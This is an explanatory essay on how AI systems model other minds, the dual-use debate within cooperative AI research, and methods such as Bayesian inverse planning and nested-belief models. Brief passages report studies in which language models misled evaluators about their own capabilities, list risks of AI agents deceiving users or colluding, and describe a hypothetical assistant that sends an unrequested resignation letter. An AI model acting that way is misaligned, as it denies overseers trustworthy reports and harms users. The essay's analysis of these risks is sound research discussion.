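# Modeling other minds in cooperative AI: a capability for cooperation, deception and exploitation

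## What it means for an AI system to model another mind

An AI system models another mind when it uses its observations of another agent, whether a person or a machine, to infer what that agent believes, wants or will do next. For example, if a pedestrian walks fast towards the road while looking at a phone, the right speed for a self-driving car depends on whether the pedestrian knows the car is there. No sensor measures that, so the software has to infer it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) used this pedestrian as one of its examples when it proposed cooperative AI, a field of research that would study how people and machines can work together for mutual benefit. The paper counted understanding other agents among the basic skills the field should build, and warned that this skill also helps anyone who wants to deceive or coerce.

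### Theory of mind and opponent modeling

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and use them to predict its behaviour. The phrase comes from *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978), which calls this ability a "theory" because nobody can observe beliefs or purposes directly, and because anyone who assumes that others have them can use that assumption to make predictions.

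Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the cage, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. She chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah saw the actor as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them. They also admitted that the experiment could not settle the matter, because Sarah might have completed a sequence she knew from experience or picked what she herself would have done. Twenty years later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the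 question.

The difficulty carries over to machines, because an agent can predict another quite well without attributing anything to it. Computer scientists have a wider term that covers both cases. Opponent modeling means building a predictive model of another agent's strategy, with or without mental states in it. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe such a model as a function: some part of the history of an interaction goes in, and a prediction about the other agent comes out, for instance its next action, its current goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to. Where the prediction concerns the other agents' whole strategies (their "policies", in the language of machine learning), *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) writes this as

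$$\hat{\pi}^{-i} = m(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the data available at time $t$ (such as the history of play), $m$ is the model, and $\hat{\pi}^{-i}$ is the resulting estimate of the policies of everyone except agent $i$. Agent $i$ then looks for its best response to that estimate. The word "opponent" dates from early work, much of which was on chess and similar games, but the other agent can equally be a partner, a customer or a pupil.

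A house sale shows the difference between the two terms. One buyer has noticed that the seller lowers the asking price after every month without an offer. That buyer has an opponent model and can predict the next cut. Another buyer has worked out that the seller has taken a job in a distant city and wants to leave by September. She predicts the same cut from the seller's goal. The two buyers' forecasts match as long as nothing changes. If the job falls through, the second buyer will expect the price cuts to stop, while the first will wrongly expect another.

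*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) looked for this difference in language models, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round by matching the other player's choice, and the hider wins by avoiding it. The opponents were programs with explicit rules for updating their beliefs, so the researchers could compare a model's forecasts with the truth. After training on examples of good play, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, earned more in both roles against an opponent of the kind it had trained on. The mean squared error of its forecasts of that opponent also fell, from 0.168 to 0.131, but this was still worse than the 0.052 that a constant guess of one half would have scored. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 chose the best available action 66.7% of the time, which rose to 96.3% when the researchers told it what the opponent believed. When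 it had to report those beliefs from the history alone, it did worse than a constant guess. These are small diagnostic tests of one very simple game, and the test with supplied beliefs used only six matches. Still, they are enough to show that good play is poor evidence of a good model of the other player's beliefs.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and interests that partly conflict

The other agent usually has a model too. The order of theory of mind is the number of beliefs nested inside one another. A buyer's belief that "the seller wants to be gone by September" is first order. "The seller thinks that I want this house and no other" is second order, and if she believes this, she has a reason to mention the other houses on her list. A third-order belief is about what the seller thinks she believes. The series has no natural end because, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*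 points out, when all agents model each other, each has to estimate what the others guess about it.

People can follow nested mental states only to a limited depth. Premack and Woodruff gave "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" as an example of nesting and said, without data, that people become uncomfortable at about four steps. Dafoe and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people managed at least seven.

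How much this matters, and to whom, depends on what the parties want. In a game of pure common interest, whatever benefits one player benefits the others, while in a game of pure conflict, one player's gain is always another's loss. In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the house sale, for example, the buyer and seller both prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about the price.

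Most situations probably contain at least some common interest. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two actions each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority leave room for some common interest. Machine learning nonetheless developed using chess, Go and two-player poker, which are games of pure conflict. By their rough count, about 10 to 15% of the citations to multi-agent research in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. So many of the techniques for predicting other agents come from games in which a prediction is useful only for beating an opponent.

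### What cooperative AI is

Cooperative AI was meant to correct that emphasis. It is defined as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The typical problem involves several principals, the term *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses for the people, groups or other entities on whose behalf agents act. An AI agent buying for a hospital and another selling for a drug company may each serve their own principal faithfully and still fail to reach a deal that would have suited everyone.

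This separates the field from AI alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between principals whose interests all matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation makes the same distinction. Its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025* (2025), states that the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives, and that the foundation will generally not consider work on aligning one artificial agent to one human.

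Good alignment does not necessarily make the horizontal problem go away. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the whole service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower number, which they split if they choose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But an agent that expects the other to choose 7 does better with 6, which brings it 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent can foresee this and choose 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither agent would want to change alone, is 0 and 0, where each gets 2. Both agents care mostly about quality, yet they end up with the lowest quality possible. This happens even though neither lacks insight into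 the other, because each step down is the best response to what an agent predicts the other will do.

Cases with several principals are still less common. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* reports that a single actor still runs most teams of AI agents, but that agents from different actors are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure.

Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation needs into four: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian has seen it. It needs communication to read a police officer's wave or warn the cars behind it of debris on the road. Commitment matters when one driver wants to cross several busy lanes and another will make room only if sure that the first will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Institutions are the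 rules and conventions that structure everyone's behaviour, from which side of the road people drive on to congestion charges.

They define understanding broadly. An agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, the behaviour of others, or the factors behind that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. An agent's predictions may be explicit, as in a program that searches through possible replies, or implicit in a strategy that has adapted to other strategies through evolution or trial and error. A familiar example of the implicit kind is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It contains no representation of the other player, but it works as if someone had predicted that cooperating first invites cooperation and that retaliating discourages another betrayal.

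If understanding can be implicit, as this broad definition allows, a developer cannot prevent it just by leaving out a component that represents beliefs. Any system that learns by interacting with others, and whose reward depends on what they do, is under some pressure to develop this understanding.

### A game in which ignorance is expensive

Dafoe and colleagues use a small game, which they call a one-sided assurance game, to show why one would want an AI system to have this ability. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Row likes both problems equally but wants to work on the same one as Column. Column would also like to work on the same problem, but prefers C whichever problem Row chooses. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

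| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better by choosing C, whatever Row does. If Row chooses C, Column gets 1 from C and 0 from D. If Row chooses D, Column gets 0.5 from C and 0 from D.

Row's decision depends on a forecast. Let $p$ be the probability that Row assigns to Column's choosing C. Then Row can expect

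$$\text{from C: } p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-0.1) = 1.1p - 0.1$$

$$\text{from D: } p \cdot 0 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1 - p$$

C is the better choice only if $1.1p - 0.1 > 1 - p$, that is, if $p > 11/21$, or about 0.52. A Row who knows nothing about Column and therefore puts the odds at even expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, and chooses D. Column chooses C, so they end up in the lower left cell, where Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Both acted reasonably, but because Row knew nothing about Column, they missed the outcome that would have given them 1 each.

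Suppose that Row knows Column's preferences. Row can see that C is always better for Column, so Row puts $p$ close to 1 and also chooses C, which avoids the loss. First-order theory of mind ("Column wants to work on C") is enough for this, because Column's best choice does not depend on what Column thinks Row will do. Row would not even need theory of mind if the two had met many times before, since a record of Column's past choices would also push $p$ over the threshold. At a first meeting there is no such record, and Column's preferences are Row's best guide.

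Knowing another agent's preferences is not always enough. In the Stag Hunt, another game in the same paper, two hunters each get 1 if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hares gets 0. Both may know these payoffs and still hunt hares, because the stag is worth trying only if a hunter thinks the probability that the other will join in is above 6/11. The other hunter faces the same choice, so each needs a belief about what the other believes, or a chance to talk.

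The assurance game is also a favorable example, so it supports only limited conclusions. Column has no reason to hide or misstate its preferences, because Row's knowing them can only help Column. Row can't use the knowledge against Column, because Row's best response to C is C, which is also what Column likes best. With the two service providers, by contrast, each agent's accurate forecast of the other was a reason to undercut it. The assurance game shows that ignorance of another's preferences can hurt both sides and that knowing them can repair the damage, but how often real situations resemble it is an empirical question.

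### Dual use and differential progress

A dual-use capability is one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a buyer who knows that the seller must be gone by September might use that knowledge either to offer a quick completion date that suits them both or to hold out until the seller is desperate.

The difference is in what the buyer is inclined to do with it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities, or dispositions (what it tends to do). A test that measures only how well a system predicts others does not measure its propensities.

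Differential progress means deliberately advancing protective or beneficial capabilities faster than dangerous ones. A project that does some good can still fail this test if it speeds up harmful uses as much as helpful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation has adopted this policy and wants to support research that advances abilities that raise welfare across a wide range of environments, relative to abilities that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of others.

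Understanding other agents comes first on the list of what cooperation requires. Without it, even Row and Column, who have every reason to work together, may fail to coordinate. But it is also the foundation's first example from cooperative AI of an ability that might do harm as well as good, which raises the question of whether a field that wants cooperation should promote it.

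## The warning in the cooperative AI agendas and the reply to it

Dafoe and colleagues, who proposed cooperative AI, raised this doubt themselves. They wrote a first draft of their agenda in August 2019, and the version they prepared for a December 2020 workshop includes a section on how the field might do harm.

### What the agendas warn about

Part of that section is about coercion, by which Dafoe and colleagues mean trying to get something from someone through threats or force. Understanding a target's weaknesses gives a coercer an important advantage.

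They make a similar point about communication, where the overlap arises during learning. When interests partly conflict, an honest agent has to learn how to send messages that others will take as honest, and how to tell whether others are lying. A deceiver needs the same two skills. In the house sale, a buyer who can't pay more than her offer has to find a way to convince the seller of this. Once she knows what convinces him, she could say the same thing to another seller when it is false.

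Dafoe and colleagues also doubt that training can easily separate skill at cooperation from skill at coercion. They regard competition between groups as one of the greatest drivers of cooperative ability. A developer might therefore want to train AI systems in competing teams, but it would then be hard to make them better at cooperating without also making them better at coercion.

Even where nobody wants to deceive or coerce, "recursive mind-reading", their term for following nested beliefs, can sometimes undermine cooperation. Their theoretical example is a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does) with a known number of rounds, where players who can follow the nesting far enough defect from the start. They also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly, perhaps because people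 who have time to think consider defecting. But those experiments concern deliberation in general, so they do not show that thinking about the other players' beliefs made anyone less generous.

The other early agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), sets out research questions for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton lists the ability to model other agents among the things that machine intelligence may change, but the short section on the downsides of the research does not mention it. Clifton's concern there is that a better understanding of how to make commitments credible might make threats more effective and more likely. Clifton also warns about bad models of other agents, rather than good ones, arguing that naive use of idealised models of rationality may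 do more harm than good, as some critics think happened in Cold War strategy.

Two years later, in a seminar on 10 March 2022, Clifton and Sammy Martin, then a PhD student, argued that the ability to understand others can make it easier to deceive and manipulate them, just as the ability to commit to peace can help someone commit to a threat. Their abstract, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), therefore recommends that the foundation pursue differential progress. They added that the foundation would need a rigorous way to define and measure this kind of progress to know whether it was succeeding, and described their own work on that as early-stage.

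*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) calls theory of mind "in a sense" dual-use and repeats their recommendation. Its examples of promising work are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations, all of which appeared in Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 paper.

The Cooperative AI Foundation now teaches a broader version of the warning in its course on the field. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the course, says that essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others' learning, behaviour or understanding of the world is dual-use. This includes punishment, which an agent can use for extortion but which social norms need to survive. One exercise asks students to look back through the papers they have read for any whose research has no downside risk.

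### The evidence from people and from language models

Most of these documents argue from examples and general considerations, but *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) collected evidence from psychology and simulations that theory of mind can support both cooperation and competition. Humans cooperate more than other primates, whose theory of mind is weaker, and children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops. But studies of school bullying found that ringleaders had better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents that could follow more layers of nested beliefs outscored those that could follow fewer.

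Most of the evidence about people is correlational. Humans differ from other primates in many ways besides theory of mind, and children learn many other things while their theory of mind develops. The bullying studies are evidence against the idea that someone who understands others well will necessarily treat them well, but they don't show that theory of mind turned any child into a bully.

Street is also concerned about who would have the ability. An assistant that understands everyone else in a negotiation would give its user a large advantage over people without one. Governments could use such assistants in diplomacy, and scammers could use them for online fraud. Oversight may also be a problem. Street puts the limit for most people at five "orders of intentionality", counting the thinker's own belief as the first. If a language model could go further, people might be unable to follow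 its reasoning.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists risks that better theory of mind might bring. Users could lose their privacy, be deceived, or become attached to a system that does not deserve their trust. AI agents could exploit one another, escalate conflicts or collude. However, many of the studies behind this list measured something other than theory of mind. In one, language models inferred writers' age, sex and education from their texts, even after the texts were anonymised. This is an inference about people, but not about their beliefs. In another, models playing a variant of the board game Diplomacy were easy to exploit. This shows that the models were weak players, and Nguyen suggests only that models with advanced theory of mind might try to exploit such players. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that language models can cause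 these kinds of harm than that theory of mind makes the harm worse.

### The warning as an argument

None of these authors sets out the warning step by step, but it comes down to something like this:

1. The ability to infer what others believe, want and will do serves whatever goals an agent has, including deception and coercion.
2. Whether an agent uses the ability to help or to harm therefore depends on its goals, or on the goals of whoever controls it.
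3. Nobody can yet make sure that those goals will be harmless.
4. Research that promotes the ability makes it stronger or more widespread, or brings it about sooner, than would otherwise have happened.
5. So promoting the ability may do harm.

The argument needs the fourth step, though it usually goes unstated. If a system would have had exactly the same ability at the same time without research on it, that research did not cause the harm.

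The conclusion is also modest. Many useful things may do harm, so anyone who argues that the field should hold back has to show that the likely harm outweighs the likely good.

As for the claim that nobody can make sure of an AI system's goals, the foundation's course gives unsolved alignment as a reason for caution, because a misaligned system with strong influence over others would be much more dangerous than one without it. The foundation generally does not fund alignment work, so it depends on others to solve the problem. But even a complete solution would not stop scammers from using AI. A system that faithfully serves a scammer is aligned with its user, and better theory of mind makes it more effective at deceiving victims.

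It is less obvious that ability and goals are independent. Ward thinks that an AI system needs preferences about preferences to care about what people want for its own sake, and a system could hardly have those if it could not represent other minds. Theory of mind might therefore be a step towards good goals, but Ward also points out that the same capacity makes spite possible, since a spiteful agent must be able to want others to be worse off. Ward mentions that GPT-4 had better theory of mind than earlier models and that human raters judged its behaviour more aligned. But GPT-4 differed from those models in many other respects, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether one caused the other.

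### The reply

The reply begins with people who lose out because they do not understand each other. Dafoe and colleagues supply most of the material for it, in other parts of the same paper:

1. To coordinate, teach or reach a fair agreement, agents need reasonably accurate beliefs about one another.
2. Agents without such beliefs can harm or fail one another even when none of them wants to.
3. Conversation, rules and habit cannot always supply those beliefs.
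4. So holding back the ability may do harm too.

Row and Column ended up working on different problems because Row did not know what Column preferred. Dafoe and colleagues also give an example on a much larger scale. Countries would gain from sharing the cost of vaccine development and disease surveillance before the next pandemic, but they differ in how much harm they expect and how much they can pay, and both are hard to estimate. They have to understand each other well enough to agree on a fair enough division. In teaching, the losses are mostly missed opportunities. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human, and it would be far more useful if people could learn directly from it. But Dafoe and colleagues list adequate theory of mind among the abilities that are still hard to build into an artificial teacher.

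Conversation can solve many of these problems, as long as the parties have enough common interest to believe each other. Dafoe and colleagues describe an investor and an entrepreneur who are each too uncertain to start a business, although their combined knowledge might show that it is worth starting. If one of them would gain by exaggerating, the other can't rely on that person's claims and has to judge by their actions.

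Clifton's agenda contains the case with the most victims. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states may go to war because each has private information about its chances and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose that two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each of them, that the first would win a war with probability $p$, and that a war would cost each country $c$. By fighting, they can expect

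$$pd - c \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)d - c$$

If they agree on $p$, perhaps because they both trust the same simulation of the war, they can draw lots with those odds instead of fighting. One side then expects $pd$ and the other $(1-p)d$, and each saves $c$.

Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war would cost each country 20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $50 - 20 = 30$ to each country, and drawing lots is worth 50. But if each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects $80 - 20 = 60$ from war, and they cannot settle peacefully because no division of 100 gives both of them 60. Now suppose one country learns the true odds while the other remains overconfident. The first will accept anything above 30, so a peaceful settlement is possible again, although the overconfident country would get the larger part. In this example, better understanding on one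 side alone could be enough to prevent a war.

Poor theory of mind can also harm people. Street imagines an assistant whose user complains about his boss and wants it to ask for clarification about a new project. The assistant instead takes the complaint as a wish to resign and sends a resignation letter. Any system that acts on people's instructions has to guess what they mean, so if a developer declines to improve its theory of mind, it will still guess, and may guess badly.

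The warning and the reply can both be right, because each is only a claim that something may do harm. The important question is the net effect on welfare, which Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize tends to be positive when increases in cooperative competence are large and broadly distributed. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. They also hope that equal gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out. Finally, they point to history, in which single cells gave way to organisms and tribes to states, and larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

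The historical argument shows which structures grew and lasted, but not whether their members or neighbours were better off. Dafoe and colleagues think that rivalry between groups plausibly drove these transitions. The hypothesis is also about cooperative competence as a whole, widely shared. It does not cover a gain in understanding without better commitments or institutions, or an ability that only a few people can afford, which is the case that worries Street. Dafoe and colleagues call for more research on when the harms outweigh the benefits.

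### Studying the ability without advancing it

Both arguments assume that the field's choices affect how fast the ability develops. *Cooperative AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, questions this. As a beginner, the employee thought the field's focus on understanding, communication and commitment sounded dangerous, because deception, manipulation and extortion need the same capabilities. The employee still thinks these capabilities are potentially dangerous, but adds that people outside cooperative AI are developing them anyway. On this view, the field should focus less on advancing them and more on studying them as they emerge and finding out how to promote beneficial cooperation while suppressing harmful tendencies.

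Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at modeling other minds without help from cooperative AI research. In work that Nguyen cites, larger models did better on tests of theory of mind, and Ward reports that training models to follow instructions also improved their results. Developers have many reasons besides theory of mind to build larger models and train them to follow instructions.

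If this is right, the Cooperative AI Foundation also has an ordinary reason to spend its money on something else, because one of its funding criteria is whether others are likely to do the work anyway. The Center for Emerging Risk Research set up the foundation with a $15 million grant, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

However, "it is coming anyway" does not fully answer the warning, because timing matters. The foundation's course gives the example of fast cars and seat belts, where the number of traffic deaths depended partly on which came first. If a research project brings theory of mind forward by two years without speeding up the safeguards, it has done harm even though the ability was inevitable.

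It is also hard to study an ability without helping to advance it. Developers can use a good test of theory of mind to see which of their systems has more of it, and then train for a higher score. This problem is real, because the Cooperative AI Foundation gives high priority to work that defines and measures cooperation-relevant capabilities. In the same grant area, the foundation also invites rigorous arguments about whether AI systems should have those capabilities at all.

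A reader who commented on the post separated "pure capabilities", such as guessing what other agents want, from "pure values", such as caring about their well-being. The reader placed character traits, such as being good at building trust, between the two, and suggested that the AI system best at building trust probably could not also be the best at lying. If that were true, developers could reduce deception by favouring the trait. But this is speculation, and confidence tricksters seem to be good at both building trust and lying.

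According to the foundation's course, people in the field often consider dual-use risks when they choose a research direction or decide whether to publish. Because publication is often irreversible, the course advises them to err on the side of caution and to consult colleagues who care about safety. It also says that nobody has a clear answer yet to what differential progress in cooperative AI would look like, just as it might have been difficult, before the first car accidents, to predict that seat belts would be important.

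### What experiments could settle

Several of these premises are empirical. If the ability is general, a system trained only on cooperative tasks should also become better at deceiving and exploiting others. Researchers could train such a system and test whether it does. If it did not, the first step of the warning would fail. In the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie, Zhao and Wilson, learning to play well did not also produce good forecasts, which gives some reason to think that the effects of training can be narrower than the warning assumes. But the experiments did not test for deception.

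If we distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, the claim that its use of an ability depends on its goals is closer to a matter of definition. Whether improving an ability changes what the system tends to do is still an empirical question. A researcher could test this by improving theory of mind in one of two otherwise identical systems and seeing whether that system became more or less honest.

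Tests can more easily show that a system's goals are harmful than that they are harmless. Nguyen cites two studies in which language models misled evaluators about their own capabilities, so a reassuring test result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody can directly check whether research makes the ability arrive sooner, because that would require observing what would have happened without the research. The best available substitute is probably to watch whether general-purpose models keep improving at theory of mind when nobody trains them for it.

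The reply is easier to test. Experimenters can give some agents accurate beliefs about their partners, withhold them from others, and compare how well the two groups do. They would also need a group that can talk and a group that follows a fixed rule, because according to the reply, talk and rules are not always enough. It would be harder to find out how often real situations resemble the assurance game, in which understanding helps everyone, and how often a negotiation with a swindler.

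These experiments would not settle all of the disagreement. If a buyer works out that the seller has to leave by September and so pays 10,000 less for the house, the seller loses exactly what the buyer gains. An experiment can measure the 10,000, but people will still disagree about whether the buyer did anything wrong.

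## How machines infer what others believe, want and will do

Methods for modeling another agent differ mainly in how much the programmer assumes about minds. At one extreme, the programmer writes down a theory of how people act on their goals, and the machine uses it to infer those goals from people's actions. At the other, a neural network learns to predict behaviour or text from examples alone.

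### From actions back to goals

Bayesian inverse planning relies on an explicit theory. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do, while inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out the goal. The program needs a list of possible goals, a probability for each one before it has seen anything (the prior), and a planner that estimates how likely each action would be if the person had that goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

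$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a self-driving car detects a pedestrian who wants either to cross the road or to reach a bus stop further along the pavement, and that the two goals are equally likely. She takes a step towards the kerb. Someone who wants to cross would do this with probability 0.8, and someone walking to the bus stop with probability 0.3. The probability that she wants to cross is now

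$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

If she takes a second step towards the kerb, and each step depends only on her goal, the probability rises to $0.64/(0.64 + 0.09)$, or about 0.88. The program can also predict her next step by averaging over both goals, which gives a probability of $0.88 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.3$, or about 0.74, that she takes a third step towards the kerb.

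The figures 0.8 and 0.3 have to come from the planner. Most versions of the method assume that people usually choose good ways of reaching their goals but sometimes slip:

$$P(a \mid g) \propto \exp(\beta \, Q_g(a))$$

Here $Q_g(a)$ measures how good action $a$ is for reaching goal $g$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If one of two actions is better by one unit, the person chooses it half the time when $\beta = 0$, about 80% of the time when $\beta = 1.4$, and about 95% of the time when $\beta = 3$. When $\beta = 0$, her actions are random, so nothing about her goal can be inferred from them.

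The same method can infer beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of a goal and a possible state of the world, and multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of each new action. In the pedestrian's case, the combinations could be of what she wants and whether she knows about the car. Suppose that she keeps walking with her eyes on her phone:

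| She wants to | She knows about the car | Before | Probability of the action | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross | no | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| cross | yes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| reach the bus stop | no | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| reach the bus stop | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The probability that she wants to cross is still 0.5, so the car has learned nothing about her goal. But the probability that she hasn't noticed the car has risen from 0.5 to 0.65, and the most dangerous combination, in which she wants to cross but hasn't noticed it, is now the most likely one.

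Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals by inverse planning. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead, participants thought B less likely than when the wall was solid, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The version of inverse planning that best matched their answers allowed the dot to change its goal on the way.

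### Mistakes, and long lists of goals

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. For example, someone who never plans more than a few steps ahead makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which applies the method to situations described in words, uses the same formula for $P(a \mid g)$ and acknowledges that it covers only random mistakes. A program that uses the formula may therefore infer a goal that this person never had.

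Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that infers people's goals by assuming that they plan a little, act, and then plan again. In one test, an agent has to unlock doors in a maze to reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, uses its first key on the nearest door, and gets stuck because it didn't collect two other keys first. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In a pilot study with eight people and ten such paths, the program's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for a version that treated mistakes as random slips.

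Their approach also needs less computation. The older method has to work out the best route to every possible goal before it can interpret a single action. In the gem maze this took an average of 154 seconds per step, and the program still did no better than guessing. The new method took 0.86 seconds per step, and three quarters of the way along the path its top guess was right 74% of the time. But it also needed a complete list of goals, and the longest list in the experiments had 20. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the goals people pursue are easily infinite, so a program of this kind can't recognise a goal that nobody put on the list.

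### When the other agent is doing the same

If the pedestrian is also thinking about what the car will infer from her steps, the car needs a nested model. The standard framework is the interactive POMDP (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of planning by an agent that can't observe everything). *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) defines it in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about what a level-0 agent believes and wants, a level-2 agent has beliefs about a level-1 agent, and so on. The program first works out what a level-0 agent would do, then uses the answer to plan for level 1. The number of levels must be finite because no computer can work with an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs.

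The amount of computation becomes a problem long before that. To judge one hypothesis about the other agent, the program must simulate how that agent would judge its own hypotheses about someone else. With ten hypotheses at each level, there are 10 combinations at the first level, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) adds that a program cannot represent beliefs nested two deep unless the programmer restricts their complexity.

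Some nested models need less computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) covers the special case where both agents can see the whole state of the world, so neither has to guess what the other has seen. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of levels. This suggests that the much faster growth in other nested models comes largely from tracking what each agent believes about a world it can't fully observe.

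Another way to save computation is to have a neural network suggest which hypotheses to check. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated world where Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but first has to work out which blocks she wants. An observer watches both and tries to tell whether Bob wants to help or hinder, which requires inferring what Bob has inferred about Alice. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations. With the network's suggestions, the program needed to sample only six of them to be about as accurate as a full search. The network's guesses about Alice's goal were right only about 17% of the time, but this was enough because the program checked them against a planner.

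Level-*k* reasoning is a much simpler kind of nested model, which economists developed to describe how people actually play games. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the usual example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the version in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026), level-0 players pick at random and average 50, so level 1 picks about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. With unlimited levels everyone picks 0, which is the only equilibrium.

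However, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that ordinary people often guess above 0, so a player who picks 0 will usually lose to them. If most of the others choose 33, the best guess is about 22. The aim is to reason one level deeper than the other players, and going any deeper makes the guess worse.

### Learning to predict from examples

All of these methods require someone to specify a planner or a starting point for level 0. In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues published a machine theory of mind network, or ToMnet, which instead learns from recorded behaviour. It makes predictions about other agents from their past actions, without a specified model of how they plan. Once trained, it can make a prediction without searching through hypotheses.

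Jha and colleagues trained a ToMnet to tell whether Bob was helping or hindering, but its accuracy was poor. They attribute this to the fact that it did not test hypotheses with a planner or reason explicitly about what Bob had inferred. The result comes from one task, chosen to require nested reasoning, so it is fairer to treat it as a weakness of ToMnet's 2018 design than of learned predictors in general. Language models, which are also learned predictors, have made this approach much more important since 2018.

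### Why behaviour does not settle what someone wants

All these methods share the problem that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and more data or a better network would not remove it. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, and runs back the way she came. She might be moving erratically towards the same destination, she might have changed her mind, or she might have finished an errand such as posting a letter. A program ranks one of these explanations above the others only because of what its programmer assumed about how often people move erratically, change their goals or run errands.

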